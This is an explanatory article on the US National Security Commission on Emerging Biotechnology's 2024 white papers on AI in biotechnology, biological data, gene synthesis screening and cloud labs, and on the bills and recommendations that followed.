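# The 2024 AI and biotechnology white papers of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

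## The commission, its 2024 papers and the terms they use

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary advisory body in the US legislative branch. Congress set it up to study biotechnology, meaning the engineering of living things and their parts for medicine, farming, manufacturing and defence, and to recommend what the federal government should do about it. In 2024 the commission's staff published nine two-page papers on artificial intelligence in biotechnology, which they call AIxBio, and on the related subjects of data about living things and DNA made to order. Staff wanted the United States to build up its biological data and laboratories quickly. They rated the risk of someone using AI to make a biological weapon as small for chatbots and larger for specialised design software.

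### Origin and status

Congress created the commission in section 1091 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2022, the yearly law that sets US defence policy. The section, which the commission reproduces in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), provides for 12 members. The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's Armed Services Committee each pick one sitting legislator and one person who is not, and four party leaders pick one member each. Members who are not sitting legislators must be recognised experts in biotechnology, in its use by policymakers and military leaders, or in national security policy.

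Inside Defense reported that the commission's first chair was Jason Kelly, co-founder and chief executive of the synthetic biology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, became chair in September 2024, after the last of the nine papers came out. NSCEB's *About the Commissioners* lists 11 members, and Kelly is not among them. Four are legislators, two from each chamber and two from each party, and the other seven come from industry, universities and former government posts.

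The commission can ask agencies for information, borrow their staff and make recommendations, but Section 1091 gives it no power to issue rules or fund programmes. Congress listed twelve subjects for it to consider, among them US competitiveness, the workforce, the risks of military biotechnology, and ways for government, industry and academia to share data while protecting privacy and security. The papers' attention to data follows directly from this list. The list does not mention artificial intelligence, so covering it depends on a broad but reasonable reading of Congress's phrase "associated technologies".

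Congress asked for an interim report within a year of the commission's establishment and a final one within two, but both came later. The interim report of December 2023 set out a three-part agenda: preparing the government for what the commission calls the age of biology, speeding up innovation, and guarding against misuse. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, included the report's opening pages and the four January 2024 papers in *Workshop Background Reading* (2024), a packet for an April 2024 meeting on AI and automated laboratories.

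NSCEB published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), on 8 April 2025. The commissioners agreed to it unanimously and asked the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years. The report groups its proposals into six "pillars", in which the Congressional Research Service counted 49 recommendations in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). A little over a year earlier, the commissioners had judged the United States still ahead of China in biotechnology, but they now thought it was falling behind in key areas.

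By law the commission closes 18 months after its final report, which would have been October 2026. Its website lists the closing date as December 2026, and the commission was still publishing a newsletter in November.

### The nine papers

By the count in NSCEB's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024), the commission published 19 white papers that year, including one on "bioliteracy", the public's grasp of biology. The nine that concern AI, biological data and gene synthesis are these:

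- **January 2024, AIxBio series, no. 1:** *Introduction to AI and Biotech*. The kinds of AI model, the case for caring about them, and three broad risks, of which the first is failing to use the technology.
- **January, no. 2:** *Emerging Technologies*. Examples already in use, from drug discovery and medical imaging to farm drones and biofuel refineries.
- **January, no. 3:** *Risks of AIxBio*. Which tools might help which people do harm.
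- **January, no. 4:** *Policy Options for AIxBio*. Steps that Congress and federal agencies could take.
- **April:** *Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*. What biological data are and why rival states want them.
- **25 April:** *Gene Synthesis Security*. How companies check orders for custom DNA, and where the checks fall short.
- **11 June:** *Driving AIxBio Innovation Through Data and Standardization*. How laboratories produce data, and why the format matters.
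- **14 June:** *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security*. A scheme for improving the checks over time.
- **31 July:** *Leveraging Biological Data*. Storage, standards and licences for data.

The four January papers form a complete set. NSCEB staff planned another set of four on data. In the April paper, labelled number 1, they announced a second on generating and standardising data, a third on protecting data from misuse and a fourth with policy ideas. The June data paper covers the topic of the promised second paper but has no number, and neither does the July paper. The commission's dated list of releases shows no third or fourth paper in the series for the rest of 2024. Staff seem to have moved the remaining topics to the final report, since at the end of the July paper they deferred the question of protecting data to the "forthcoming report to Congress".

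Each of the nine papers ends with a note that staff wrote it with input from the commissioners. In seven of them, staff added that the content and recommendations "do not necessarily represent positions officially adopted by the Commission". In the other two, the January policy-options paper and the June paper on gene synthesis, NSCEB staff instead described the contents as ideas the commission "is considering as we move toward official policy recommendations". This wording ties the ideas more closely to the commission than the usual disclaimer does, but it is not an endorsement.

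The verbs help distinguish staff proposals from the commission's recommendations. Staff wrote the January 2024 options almost entirely in terms of what Congress or an agency "could" do. In June, they wrote that Congress "should" designate a body to oversee gene synthesis. Of the commissioners' own 49 recommendations in 2025, 18 say what Congress "must" do and 31 what it "should" do. Quoting a 2024 paper as the commission's position therefore overstates the paper's authority. The commission's ideas could still reach a bill quickly, because four commissioners sit in Congress. In 2024, those four introduced agriculture bills that, by NSCEB's account, the commission had written.

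### Chatbots and biological design tools

Most of the staff's conclusions about risk depend on a distinction between two kinds of AI model. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is trained mainly on text and answers in plain language. A biological design tool (BDT) is trained on biological data, such as gene sequences or protein structures, and predicts or designs biological molecules or systems. In the first January paper, NSCEB staff compared the two by their inputs, their outputs and what they require of the user. By "inputs" they chiefly meant training data, not what a user types in.

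Staff used proteins as the paper's example. Proteins are large molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. Each is a chain of smaller units that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape largely explains what the protein does. Measuring a shape in the laboratory is slow. Staff wrote that scientists had determined the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins, compared with billions of known protein sequences.

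A researcher might have the sequence of a protein whose shape nobody has measured. She can ask a chatbot about it in ordinary English. The chatbot will draw on what people have written about that protein and its relatives, and may suggest why her last experiment failed. Or she can give the sequence to AlphaFold, a design tool from Google DeepMind, which predicts the protein's structure. Scientists have used such tools to predict hundreds of millions of structures, according to the commission's 2025 report.

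| | LLM chatbot | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Vast amounts of writing, usually from the internet | Gene sequences, microscope images, 3-D structures |
| Produces | Answers in plain language | Predictions, simulations and designs |
| Asks of the user | The ability to type a question | Knowledge of biology and computer science |
| Given the unmeasured protein | An account of what is in the literature | A predicted shape |

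The commission's staff credited the comparison to Stephanie Batalis's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. They also adapted the table in their risk paper from it. Batalis is more specific about why design tools are hard to use. The user has to choose a biological system to work on, pick the right tool for it and set the physical parameters, and each choice takes some understanding of how molecules interact. The tool then returns a set of predictions, and someone has to compare them, make the molecule in a laboratory and test whether it behaves as predicted. It often may not, because results in a test tube can differ from those in a living animal.

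Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separated the risks of LLMs from those of BDTs some months before Batalis did. The distinction has lasted. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting, with NSCEB officials present, where some participants worried about language models putting knowledge within reach of more people and others about design tools extending what experts can do.

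The two types of model differ in their training data, not in the style of the software. In the second January paper, NSCEB staff described ProGen, a Salesforce system that generates proteins not found in nature, as the same general sort of generative AI as ChatGPT, but trained on biology instead of human language. Staff also acknowledged that many other types of model exist and said they had picked these two types to keep the comparison manageable.

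The other feature, that design tools need an expert user, is more likely to change. It describes the software of autumn 2023, the date Batalis gave for her analysis. A chatbot that could run a design tool for a beginner would remove much of the barrier. Batalis judged such "interpreters" promising but immature. NSCEB staff pointed to an early commercial case, a chatbot interface that the drug-discovery company Recursion had built for a suite of design tools, and noted that only people at the company could use it. If the two kinds of model merge, the distinction between the table's columns will no longer hold.

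### Biological data, gene synthesis and cloud labs

The other terms in the papers refer to steps in what biologists call the design-build-test-learn cycle. Researchers train a model on data, use it to design a molecule, have the DNA for that molecule made, test the molecule in a laboratory, and feed the results back in as new data.

Biological data are recorded information about the structure, function or processes of living things. In the April data paper NSCEB staff took the term to cover everything from whole organisms, and how they interact with their surroundings, down to cells and single molecules. Much of the discussion concerns what biologists call 'omics data, which NSCEB staff sorted in July into five kinds:

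- genomic data, describing an organism's DNA;
- transcriptomic data, describing the messenger RNA that cells read to make proteins;
- proteomic data, describing the proteins themselves;
- metabolomic data, describing small molecules such as sugars and fats;
- epigenomic data, describing reversible chemical changes to DNA and its packaging that leave the underlying sequence alone.

A dataset also needs metadata, which records where a sample came from, how the laboratory handled it and which instrument measured it. Without good metadata, the data can be close to useless to anyone else. Commission staff gave the example of genetic sequences from a lung tumour labelled only "cancer", which a lung-cancer researcher may never find. AI-ready data is data recorded and described in a standard, machine-readable way so that AI models can be trained on it.

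Gene synthesis is the making of physical DNA from a sequence in a computer file. The commission's staff gave it two papers of its own because it is the step that turns a digital design into physical material. Researchers rarely need to do it themselves. In the usual process, as NSCEB staff described it, a researcher designs a sequence and sends it to one of several dozen companies around the world. The company, or a contractor, checks who the customer is and compares the sequence with a database of sequences of concern, such as parts of known pathogens and toxins. The company then either makes and ships the DNA or refuses the order, in which case it may alert the authorities. These checks are called gene synthesis screening. When the paper came out in April 2024, the guidance on screening was voluntary, and many orders went through without it. Some laboratories could also bypass the companies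 by buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA on site.

A cloud lab is an automated laboratory whose instruments outside researchers operate remotely. NSCEB staff named Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial operator, as an example of robots already making and checking DNA and proteins. Many automated laboratories serve only their owners and so are not cloud labs, but they use similar machinery. Robots carry samples between instruments, and the measurements go straight into software. In the June data paper, staff explained that robots reduce the variation that arises when different people, or the same person on different days, carry out the same instructions slightly differently. Even the angle of a pipette can affect a measurement. Robots also need fewer resources for each data point. However, they are expensive to install, and switching to a new type of data may mean buying new equipment, rearranging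 the room and reworking the experimental protocol, so manual work remains more flexible.

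## The case for building data and laboratories first, and what Congress did with it

In the first January paper, NSCEB staff put failure to use AI first among the risks, ahead of inaccurate models and harmful biological agents. They argued that a country that neglected AI would make discoveries later and might lose ground to its competitors. On this view, delay is itself a security risk, and a safeguard that slows research has to justify the delay.

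### Why staff put data first

By January 2024 biology had not had what NSCEB staff called a "ChatGPT moment", but they thought it was on the verge of one. They meant a model, or a suite of models, that would speed up the development of drugs, foods and industrial chemicals. NSCEB staff wrote in the policy-options paper that companies in the United States, China and elsewhere were pursuing it. They wanted the United States to get there first, partly for the benefits and partly so that it could lead on international norms for responsible use.

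In the June data paper, NSCEB staff called biological data "a bottleneck" and expected models to succeed only where suitable training data existed. Makers of chatbots could draw on the text of the internet, but biologists have nothing comparable. A model meant to predict something about people, for instance, needs data from many people and many measurements of each one. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes only because laboratories had already measured so many. A rival can quickly copy a published algorithm, whereas a large and consistent dataset takes years of laboratory work, and its owner can keep it private. If this is right, the country that solves the data problem will gain a lead that others will struggle to close.

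The second January paper gives examples of the uses staff hoped to see more of. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory were using data from biofuel refineries to train an algorithm that adjusts the machinery to whatever plant material arrives. The ATOM Alliance, a public-private partnership, had used an AI platform to improve an existing cancer drug. The company Protera had used AI to find proteins that make bread last longer and increase its nutritional value. Most of the paper's examples come from health, which staff attributed to heavy past US investment in that field. This fits their view that AI advances where the data already exist. For several examples, including the bread, staff cited only the company's own website, so the list illustrates how AI is used without measuring the gains.

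More data may not always improve a model. Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NSCEB’s Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, a joint comment from four biosecurity organisations, agreed that models need good datasets. But they pointed to early research on protein models in which performance also depended on the model's size and training. They wanted experiments to establish which tasks benefit from extra data. The staff's case still holds, but these points suggest paying for data suited to particular tasks rather than for volume.

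### From measurements to usable datasets

The June paper describes four ways to acquire data. A researcher can reuse public data, which costs little but may not suit her question and takes a long time to check and reformat. She can run experiments by hand, which gives her the most control, or in an automated laboratory, which produces more data but is less flexible. She can also use newer methods that create tens of thousands of biological variants in one test tube and measure them all at once, but these methods require several kinds of expertise and a lot of fine-tuning, and they do not work for every type of data. NSCEB staff expected automation and the newer methods to supply the very large datasets that future models would need, which is why a discussion of data leads to cloud labs.

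Data must also be described consistently if researchers are to combine it, as the lung-tumour example shows. Suppose three laboratories have sequenced such tumours. One labels its data "lung carcinoma". Another writes only "cancer". The third writes "lung carcinoma" but does not record its instrument or how it prepared the tissue. A researcher who searches for "lung carcinoma" misses the second dataset. She finds the third, but cannot tell whether it differs from the first because the tumours differ or because the laboratories worked differently. A model trained on both might learn to recognise the laboratory instead of the disease, so she can safely use only the first. In the July paper, NSCEB staff attributed such problems to a lack of consistent standards for metadata, in which they also included the project's aim and the terms of use.

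Storage is also a problem. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds many of the main US databases, universities and non-profits run others, and a research programme without lasting storage may be unable to keep its data. Staff described the US databases as small beside those of countries like China, but gave no figures. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the data chapter of NSCEB's 2025 report, the commissioners called NIH's main genomic collection one of the most comprehensive in the world. They attributed its weakness to NIH spreading the data over separate databases that were not designed to be used together, which is a more convincing explanation than size.

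Each database owner sets its own licence terms, and some forbid users to alter or share data even when there is no privacy or security concern. The terms on federally funded data can also stop researchers from claiming intellectual property in what they develop from it.

NSCEB staff wrote in April that China funds a national gene bank and controls who may use its contents. In 2025 the commissioners added that China exploits public data from the United States and other countries while closing off its own. This complaint is in tension with the one about licences, because looser terms on American data would help Chinese researchers as well as American ones unless someone vetted the people requesting access.

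### From seven options to four recommendations

Staff set out seven proposals for promoting innovation in the policy-options paper in January, before any of the data papers appeared. The table traces each proposal through the data chapter of the 2025 report and later bills and programmes.

| Option, January 2024 | Data chapter, April 2025 | Later bills and programmes |
|---|---|---|
| A central office to make agencies coordinate, collect and store biological data | WOBD (4.1A) and standards for AI-ready data (4.1B) | A bill for each, introduced in 2026 |
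| A high-performance computing cluster for biology | No cluster, though the WOBD would offer computing tools | Not in the data bills |
| A biotechnology pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing and data service | Absent | Under the WOBD bill, its managers would work with the existing resource |
| A national network of cloud labs | Network in three phases (4.1D) | Bill introduced; National Science Foundation (NSF) programme under way |
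| A consortium of government, industry and universities | Absent | Only advisory boards |
| A working group with allies, for example in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership | Absent | Broader bills on biotechnology diplomacy |
| A Defense Department "sandbox" for trying out early uses | Absent | Not in the data bills |

The commissioners kept the proposals for data and cloud labs and made them far more detailed. The data agenda no longer included the computing cluster, the consortium or the sandbox. The commissioners added a plan to sequence the wildlife of public lands, which was not among the seven ideas.

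Recommendation 4.1A is the only one of the four that Congress "must" carry out. It would have the Department of Energy create the Web of Biological Data (WOBD), a single entry point where researchers could access standardised data from many sources. In 2024 staff had imagined an office with authority over other agencies, but the commissioners proposed a service managed by one of the department's national laboratories. The laboratory would spend the first two years testing the system on existing datasets, then start connecting it to all existing data from federally funded sources.

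**Recommendation 4.1B** would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define AI-ready biological data. The commissioners set six minimum criteria. The data should:

- be compatible with the WOBD;
- be available within a year of collection through an application programming interface, which lets one program request data from another;
- carry machine-readable metadata that make reuse possible;
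- allow conversion to a common scale, so that researchers can pool them with other datasets;
- include all the experiment's controls and outputs;
- be available in raw, unprocessed form.

These criteria would solve most of the lung-tumour researcher's problems. With the raw measurements and the controls, she could process the datasets in the same way and see how much the laboratories differed. NIST would spend two years testing the definition, partly to make sure it did not overburden researchers, then three more putting it into force. The requirement would apply to large datasets from federally funded research, with exemptions granted case by case.

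Recommendation 4.1C is the sequencing plan. The Department of the Interior would start with five national parks, chosen by competition, then add 20 more before moving on to other federal land. The commissioners saw a particular need for non-human data and noted that penicillin came from studying a fungus.

Under Recommendation 4.1D, NSF would first assess existing cloud labs and plan a network, then fund at least two new labs, and later at least three more. The commissioners justified public funding on the grounds that few institutions can afford to build an automated laboratory and keep specialists to run it on their own.

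### What Congress introduced and what it enacted

Each of the four recommendations now has its own bill. Another bill would create the commission's proposed National Biotechnology Coordination Office, which would coordinate research, regulation and security policy across the government.

| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National Biotechnology Initiative Act (H.R. 2756) | Creates the coordination office | Introduced April 2025 |
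| Cloud LAB Act (S. 2676, H.R. 7801) | Creates the cloud-lab network | Introduced August 2025 in the Senate, March 2026 in the House |
| America's Living Library Act (H.R. 7832, S. 4023) | Sequences organisms on public lands | Introduced early 2026 |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (H.R. 7907, S. 4069) | Has NIST set standards | Introduced early 2026 |
| Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307, S. 4770) | Creates the WOBD | Introduced June 2026 |
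| Fiscal 2025 and 2026 NDAAs | Set defence policy, with biotechnology provisions | Enacted |
| Fiscal 2027 NDAA | The same | Through both Armed Services Committees, not final in October 2026 |

As of spring 2026, the unofficial tracker congress.wiki showed no progress beyond introduction and referral to committee for three standalone bills, the *Cloud LAB Act of 2025*, the *Cloud LAB Act of 2026* and the *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act*. In its August newsletter, NSCEB (2026) still described the standalone WOBD bill as introduced.

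The bills mostly follow the recommendations closely and add dates, money and oversight. According to NSCEB's fact sheet *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act (Cloud LAB Act)* (2026), NSF would have two new laboratories within two years and five within four. NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026* (2026) describes how NIST would consider the size of a grant, the data involved and the recipient's expertise before deciding who must comply, which matters because small laboratories would find the paperwork hardest. Under the U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), a national laboratory would test a first version within two years and open the full version to US researchers within five. The bill authorises $340 million for the first three years and $80 million for each of the next two, $500 million in all, but Congress would still have to appropriate the funds.

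The yearly defence law has been the more productive route. In December 2024, four months before its final report, the commission announced a set of biotechnology provisions in the fiscal 2025 law, so some of its early proposals could become law without first appearing in that report. Burlin O'Connell (2025), who heads the Massachusetts biotechnology trade group MassBio, counted 17 of the commission's recommended provisions in the final text of the fiscal 2026 bill. Her *CEO Innovation Policy Update* singled out a Biotechnology Management Office to run the Pentagon's work in the field and new authority for the Pentagon to fund pilot plants.

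For fiscal 2027, the House committee approved a Defense Department pilot programme for cloud laboratories, at least one of them for biotechnology, according to NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026). The Senate committee's provisions, described in NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026), include no cloud-laboratory programme. House members also submitted amendments to add the National Biotechnology Initiative Act and America's Living Library Act to the defence bill, according to NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process*, which lists submitted amendments, not adopted ones. The bill was not yet final on 6 October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both committees.

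By the commission's count, 40 of its recommendations had seen "legislative action" by August 2026, but that includes bills that were only introduced. In September, NSCEB (2026) reported that 26 provisions had been signed into law, reflecting 25 recommendations "in full or in part".

Cloud labs have advanced furthest in practice, and did so without the Cloud LAB Act. By early August 2026, NSF had awarded $380 million over four years to 20 teams for a national network of programmable laboratories. Its original call had offered up to $100 million. The Astera Institute, a science philanthropy, added more than $20 million. The network is several times larger than five new laboratories, and it is broader than what the commission asked for because it also covers chemistry, metals and electronics.

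### How much of this came from the papers

The bills are easy to trace to the 2025 report, since the commission's chair, Senator Young, sponsored or co-sponsored all four data bills in the Senate, and the commission publishes fact sheets inviting other members to sign on. Its influence outside Congress is harder to judge. ECO Magazine's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act Introduced to Support US Leadership* counted four of the commission's recommendations reflected in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, including cloud labs and AI-ready data. Michele Hujber, writing for the science-policy organisation SSTI, wrote that the commission's report "appears to be, in part" a source for the plan and for related executive orders. NSF provides firmer evidence, since it said its laboratory programme implements one of the commission's recommendations, though it also credited the Action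 Plan.

It is much harder to credit the 2024 papers themselves. There is clear continuity, since the April paper was called *Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* and the commissioners gave their data chapter almost the same title a year later, but many of the ideas were already in circulation. For the claim that every institution organises its data differently, the commissioners cited a White House report on data for the bioeconomy from December 2023, a month before the first AIxBio paper. Staff openly took the sandbox from a bill on quantum computing, the allied working group from a bill called the Five AIs Act, and the research-resource pilot from President Biden's executive order on AI. For cloud labs they pointed to existing facilities. The papers made a smaller but real contribution by gathering these ideas into one agenda for biology, which legislators on the commission could then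 carry forward.

### Who should have access

Malicious researchers can also use data and laboratories built for legitimate work. Commission staff acknowledged this in April 2024, writing that data on pathogens are important for basic research but could also help someone engineer a pathogen to be more harmful.

Hopkins and colleagues supported both the data office and the cloud labs, and objected mainly to the order of events. They worried about a narrow category of data, such as measurements of how easily a virus spreads or escapes immunity. Automated laboratories could eventually produce such data in bulk, although the group accepted that they could not yet. It wanted to control access to this data and make the rest widely available.

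The commissioners moved some way towards this position in 2025. They wanted security designed into the WOBD from the start, in proportion to the sensitivity of the data, so that a plant genome would have lighter controls than a medical record. The WOBD bill goes further, requiring tiers of access, "biannual" checks by an outside body, and limits on access for adversarial countries and for countries that do not share their own data. At least one of the advisory board's 12 members must be an expert on biosecurity research.

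But the bill does not define the tiers or state which pathogen data belong in the strictest one, which is the hardest part. The limits on countries address the complaint about China but would do little about a dangerous user inside the United States. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a non-profit research group, took up the problem in an April 2026 memo. It proposed building on the WOBD with a federal system of managed access, which would keep most data easy to reach and put safeguards around the sensitive part (EBRC, 2026). It also warned that agencies were already assembling biological data for the Genesis Mission, the government's programme of AI for science, without coordinated rules.

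Other proposals deal with theft and foreign transfer. Bills from September would have the federal cybersecurity agency strengthen protection of biotechnology and genomic data (Starks, 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*). The Senate committee's version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would bar certain organisations that work with the Pentagon from giving sensitive synthetic-biology information to foreign entities of concern. Neither measure would determine which researchers may use the most sensitive data.

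The disagreement over timing now has practical consequences for cloud labs. Staff presented them in 2024 as a "safe and secure laboratory venue", and a shared facility can log every experiment and turn customers away. Hopkins and colleagues replied that such laboratories also reduce the skill an experiment requires, and that operators have few ways to verify what is in the samples they receive. They wanted checks on customers and samples, and logs of users and experiments, in place before a national network opened, or at least by the time it did. The Cloud LAB Act would require safeguards on access and security, but NSF is building its network without the Act. NSF stressed remote access, open science and rapid publication of data when it announced the awards, and did not mention screening users or samples. The terms of the individual awards may still require such screening.

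## How the papers proposed to manage risk, and what biosecurity groups answered

Whether a safeguard is justified depends partly on how much AI adds to the danger. NSCEB staff estimated this in the third January paper, *Risks of AIxBio*, which the National Academies reprinted for their workshop. The staff told policymakers to consider the type of tool, the user's skill at laboratory biology, and the user's intent.

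### How staff rated the risk

Staff combined the first two factors in a table, which reads as follows in paraphrase.

| | LLM | BDT |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Can gather and summarise what people already know about pathogens. Might convince a novice that this is all the knowledge a weapon requires. | Probably out of reach without deep knowledge of biology and computing. No current concern. |
| Expert | Can gather information, help with failed experiments and suggest ideas, including harmful ones. No current concern. | Can save time by pointing to promising experiments. Could help design more harmful pathogens, or ones that evade screening or detection. Small chance of a harmful design by accident. |

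Staff judged that LLMs did not yet significantly raise the risk of someone creating a biological weapon, because chatbots offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet and could not provide the hands-on training needed to work with viruses. Staff worried more about design tools, but only if malicious experts with extensive scientific training used them.

The point about the internet is the weaker of the two, because public information can still be hard to find, and staff acknowledged that chatbots could help people collect and digest it quickly. Staff also listed ideas for new pathogens or toxins among a chatbot's "advantages" for an expert, but recorded no risk of concern. That makes sense only if experts would have such ideas anyway, which staff did not say.

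The table omits intent, which staff thought was hard to determine. They discussed it mainly to point out that a model trained on incomplete data could mislead a well-meaning researcher into making something more harmful than she intended. Safeguards therefore had to deal with errors as well as misuse.

Staff acknowledged that few studies had measured whether any particular large language model or biological design tool made a harmful agent more likely. Researchers had used design tools to generate potentially risky sequences on a computer, but had not yet shown whether those sequences could do harm once physically made. The ratings were informed judgments, and staff called the paper a "current snapshot".

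### Four options for oversight

In the policy-options paper, NSCEB staff suggested two ways to oversee AI models and two ways to assess future risk.

- **Publication standards.** Agencies could bring AI developers and scientific journals together to write guidance on publishing the code of potentially harmful models, and on guardrails for models open to the public.
- **An independent assessment group.** Congress could authorise NIST to set one up in consultation with the intelligence agencies. Its members would come from universities and industry, and would need to work fast enough not to hold up research.
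- **Yearly intelligence assessments.** These would cover emerging threats and possible countermeasures, in an unclassified report with an optional classified annex. The findings would supply the justification for different kinds of oversight.
- **A global competitive analysis.** A new office would compare US biotechnology with that of rival countries, so that the government could set its oversight without giving up an advantage.

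All four would produce guidance or information. Staff did not propose requiring developers to submit their models for assessment or giving anyone the power to delay a release.

### Gene synthesis: the gaps and the proposed cycle

Screening DNA orders is a later safeguard, and in April 2024 NSCEB staff found gaps at almost every step. Companies had no agreed list of worrying sequences beyond those known to belong to certain pathogens. The Department of Health and Human Services and the industry's own consortium had issued differing voluntary guidance. No law required a company to act on a suspicious order, and the government knew little about what companies did in practice. There were also no standards for protecting synthesis machines and sequence databases from tampering.

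Staff expected good screening to catch accidental orders and unsophisticated attackers, but not to stop a sophisticated state or group, which could make DNA without a commercial supplier. This is hard to reconcile with the risk paper, in which staff worried most about experts with design tools. Staff also feared that AI might one day design harmful DNA that resembled nothing in the screening databases, though they thought this was probably beyond the tools of 2024.

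In June, NSCEB staff proposed that Congress designate a body to run screening as a repeating cycle:

1. The government tries out rules with a sample of companies and users, then sets baseline standards for suppliers that are based in the United States or ship to it.
2. Joint exercises check that companies meet the standards, so that the government need not take their word for it. Separate voluntary exercises look for weaknesses in the standards themselves.
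3. Companies report concerning activity in tiers, using thresholds that the government sets.
4. A forum of companies, users and others reviews what has happened, and the responsible body revises the standards.

The tiers were proposed because companies chose their own thresholds for reporting, and many set them so high that few reports resulted. Under the scheme, a company might automatically log a weak match from a well-known university laboratory, but contact the authorities at once about a close match ordered by someone it could not identify. If many companies logged the same weak match and every order turned out to be harmless, the government would have evidence for changing the criteria.

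Staff left open whether an agency or a public-private partnership should run the scheme, and suggested the way the aviation industry shares safety data as one model. They warned that a law unable to adapt could be ineffective or burdensome, or even create incentives that worsened security.

### The joint reply of April 2024

Hopkins and colleagues sent their comments on 9 April 2024, before either gene synthesis paper came out, so they were answering the January options and the interim report. They wrote for the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the biological programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. The four organisations supported most of the options. Their main complaint was that staff had not said which risks should take priority, or what should happen once an assessment found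 a risk.

The biosecurity groups wanted the commission to give priority to two kinds of AI capability. One would make it easier to bring back viruses with pandemic potential that are extinct or exist only in laboratories and repositories. The other would make it easier to create new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic. A disease that spreads can do far more damage than the original release, so a single failure could be catastrophic. Because both kinds are narrow, strict rules for them would not affect the vast majority of AI work in biology.

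Hopkins and colleagues also wanted checks to begin long before anyone ordered DNA. They wanted the federal government to review potentially harmful algorithms before anyone funded or started the work. They expected a heavy emphasis on publication standards to fail, because by the time a paper reaches a journal, researchers have already shared the work among collaborators and devices, often insecurely. Publishers had frequently asked the government to make these decisions sooner.

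For highly capable models, the group proposed mandatory evaluation before deployment, including red teaming, in which testers try to elicit dangerous capabilities. An agency would audit the developers' tests and tell Congress what further powers it needed. At the time it was unclear whether any agency could audit a model, or act if it found one dangerous. The group also wanted mandatory screening of all DNA orders and customers, and a rule that all buyers, whether or not they had federal funding, use only suppliers that screen.

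The group accepted that comparisons with competing countries were useful but did not want oversight "primarily calibrated" to them. It argued that protecting the public should come first. This is persuasive for pandemic risks, since a model does not become less dangerous because a rival has a similar one. Competition matters more when choosing among safeguards that work about equally well, since the government then has good reason to prefer the fastest.

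Staff had argued for flexibility because AI models keep advancing, so their risks keep changing, and because a slow assessment could stifle innovation. In *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, the security chapter of NSCEB's 2025 report, the commissioners added that the government had taken 13 years to update its guidance on gene synthesis screening and 10 to modernise its oversight of research open to misuse. They also wrote that lists of dangerous organisms worked poorly for new or little-understood risks, and that agencies did not routinely evaluate their own rules, so nobody knew how much the rules improved safety or hindered innovation.

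Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, similarly described US screening as the product of a series of reactive steps. But this history is an argument for updating rules, not for making them voluntary, because the guidance that went 13 years without an update was already voluntary. Hopkins and colleagues also wanted rapid assessments for most tools and rigorous ones only for the dangerous few. The real disagreement was therefore over whether the government should be able to hold back a model when evidence of its dangers was still limited, rather than over speed.

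### What the commissioners adopted

In Recommendation 4.4A, the commissioners wrote that Congress "must" direct the executive branch to advance safe, secure and responsible biotechnology. As one way to do it, they suggested a new body, probably in the Department of Commerce, which already promotes innovation and houses NIST. It would have five duties:

- identify new risks and weaknesses in oversight, with help from laboratory tests, no-fault reporting and a channel for whistleblowers;
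- fund research on safety and security, including machine learning that judges how worrying an unfamiliar sequence is;
- develop best practices and encourage people to use them;
- consolidate and oversee biosecurity policy, starting with the federal programme for listed pathogens and toxins and the enforcement of gene synthesis screening;
- work with other countries on standards and share technical advances.

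By supporting enforcement, the commissioners moved much closer to Hopkins and colleagues on DNA, but they did not follow the group on AI. None of the five duties would require anyone to evaluate an AI model before its release. The closest is "lab testing of equipment and advanced tools". The recommendation also omits the publication standards. NSCEB addressed the competitive analysis elsewhere in the report, where it called for an Office of Global Competition Analysis.

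In September 2025 NTI endorsed the idea of a new body but asked for an "agile and independent" national agency. Independence matters because Commerce would otherwise be both promoting and policing the industry. NTI also wanted 1 to 2 per cent of federal biotechnology investment to go to biosecurity and biosafety, or $150 million to $300 million of the commission's proposed $15 billion. NTI also proposed that agencies be required to consider security before funding research that could be misused. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would receive at least $8 million a year, partly to develop safety standards for AI in biology. NTI had signed the 2024 demand for mandatory model evaluations but did not repeat it in these recommendations.

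### Federal policy since the 2023 AI order

The first federal screening requirement came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Under that order, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April 2024, four days after the commission's first gene synthesis paper. The framework made federal funding for life-science research conditional on buying DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that followed it.

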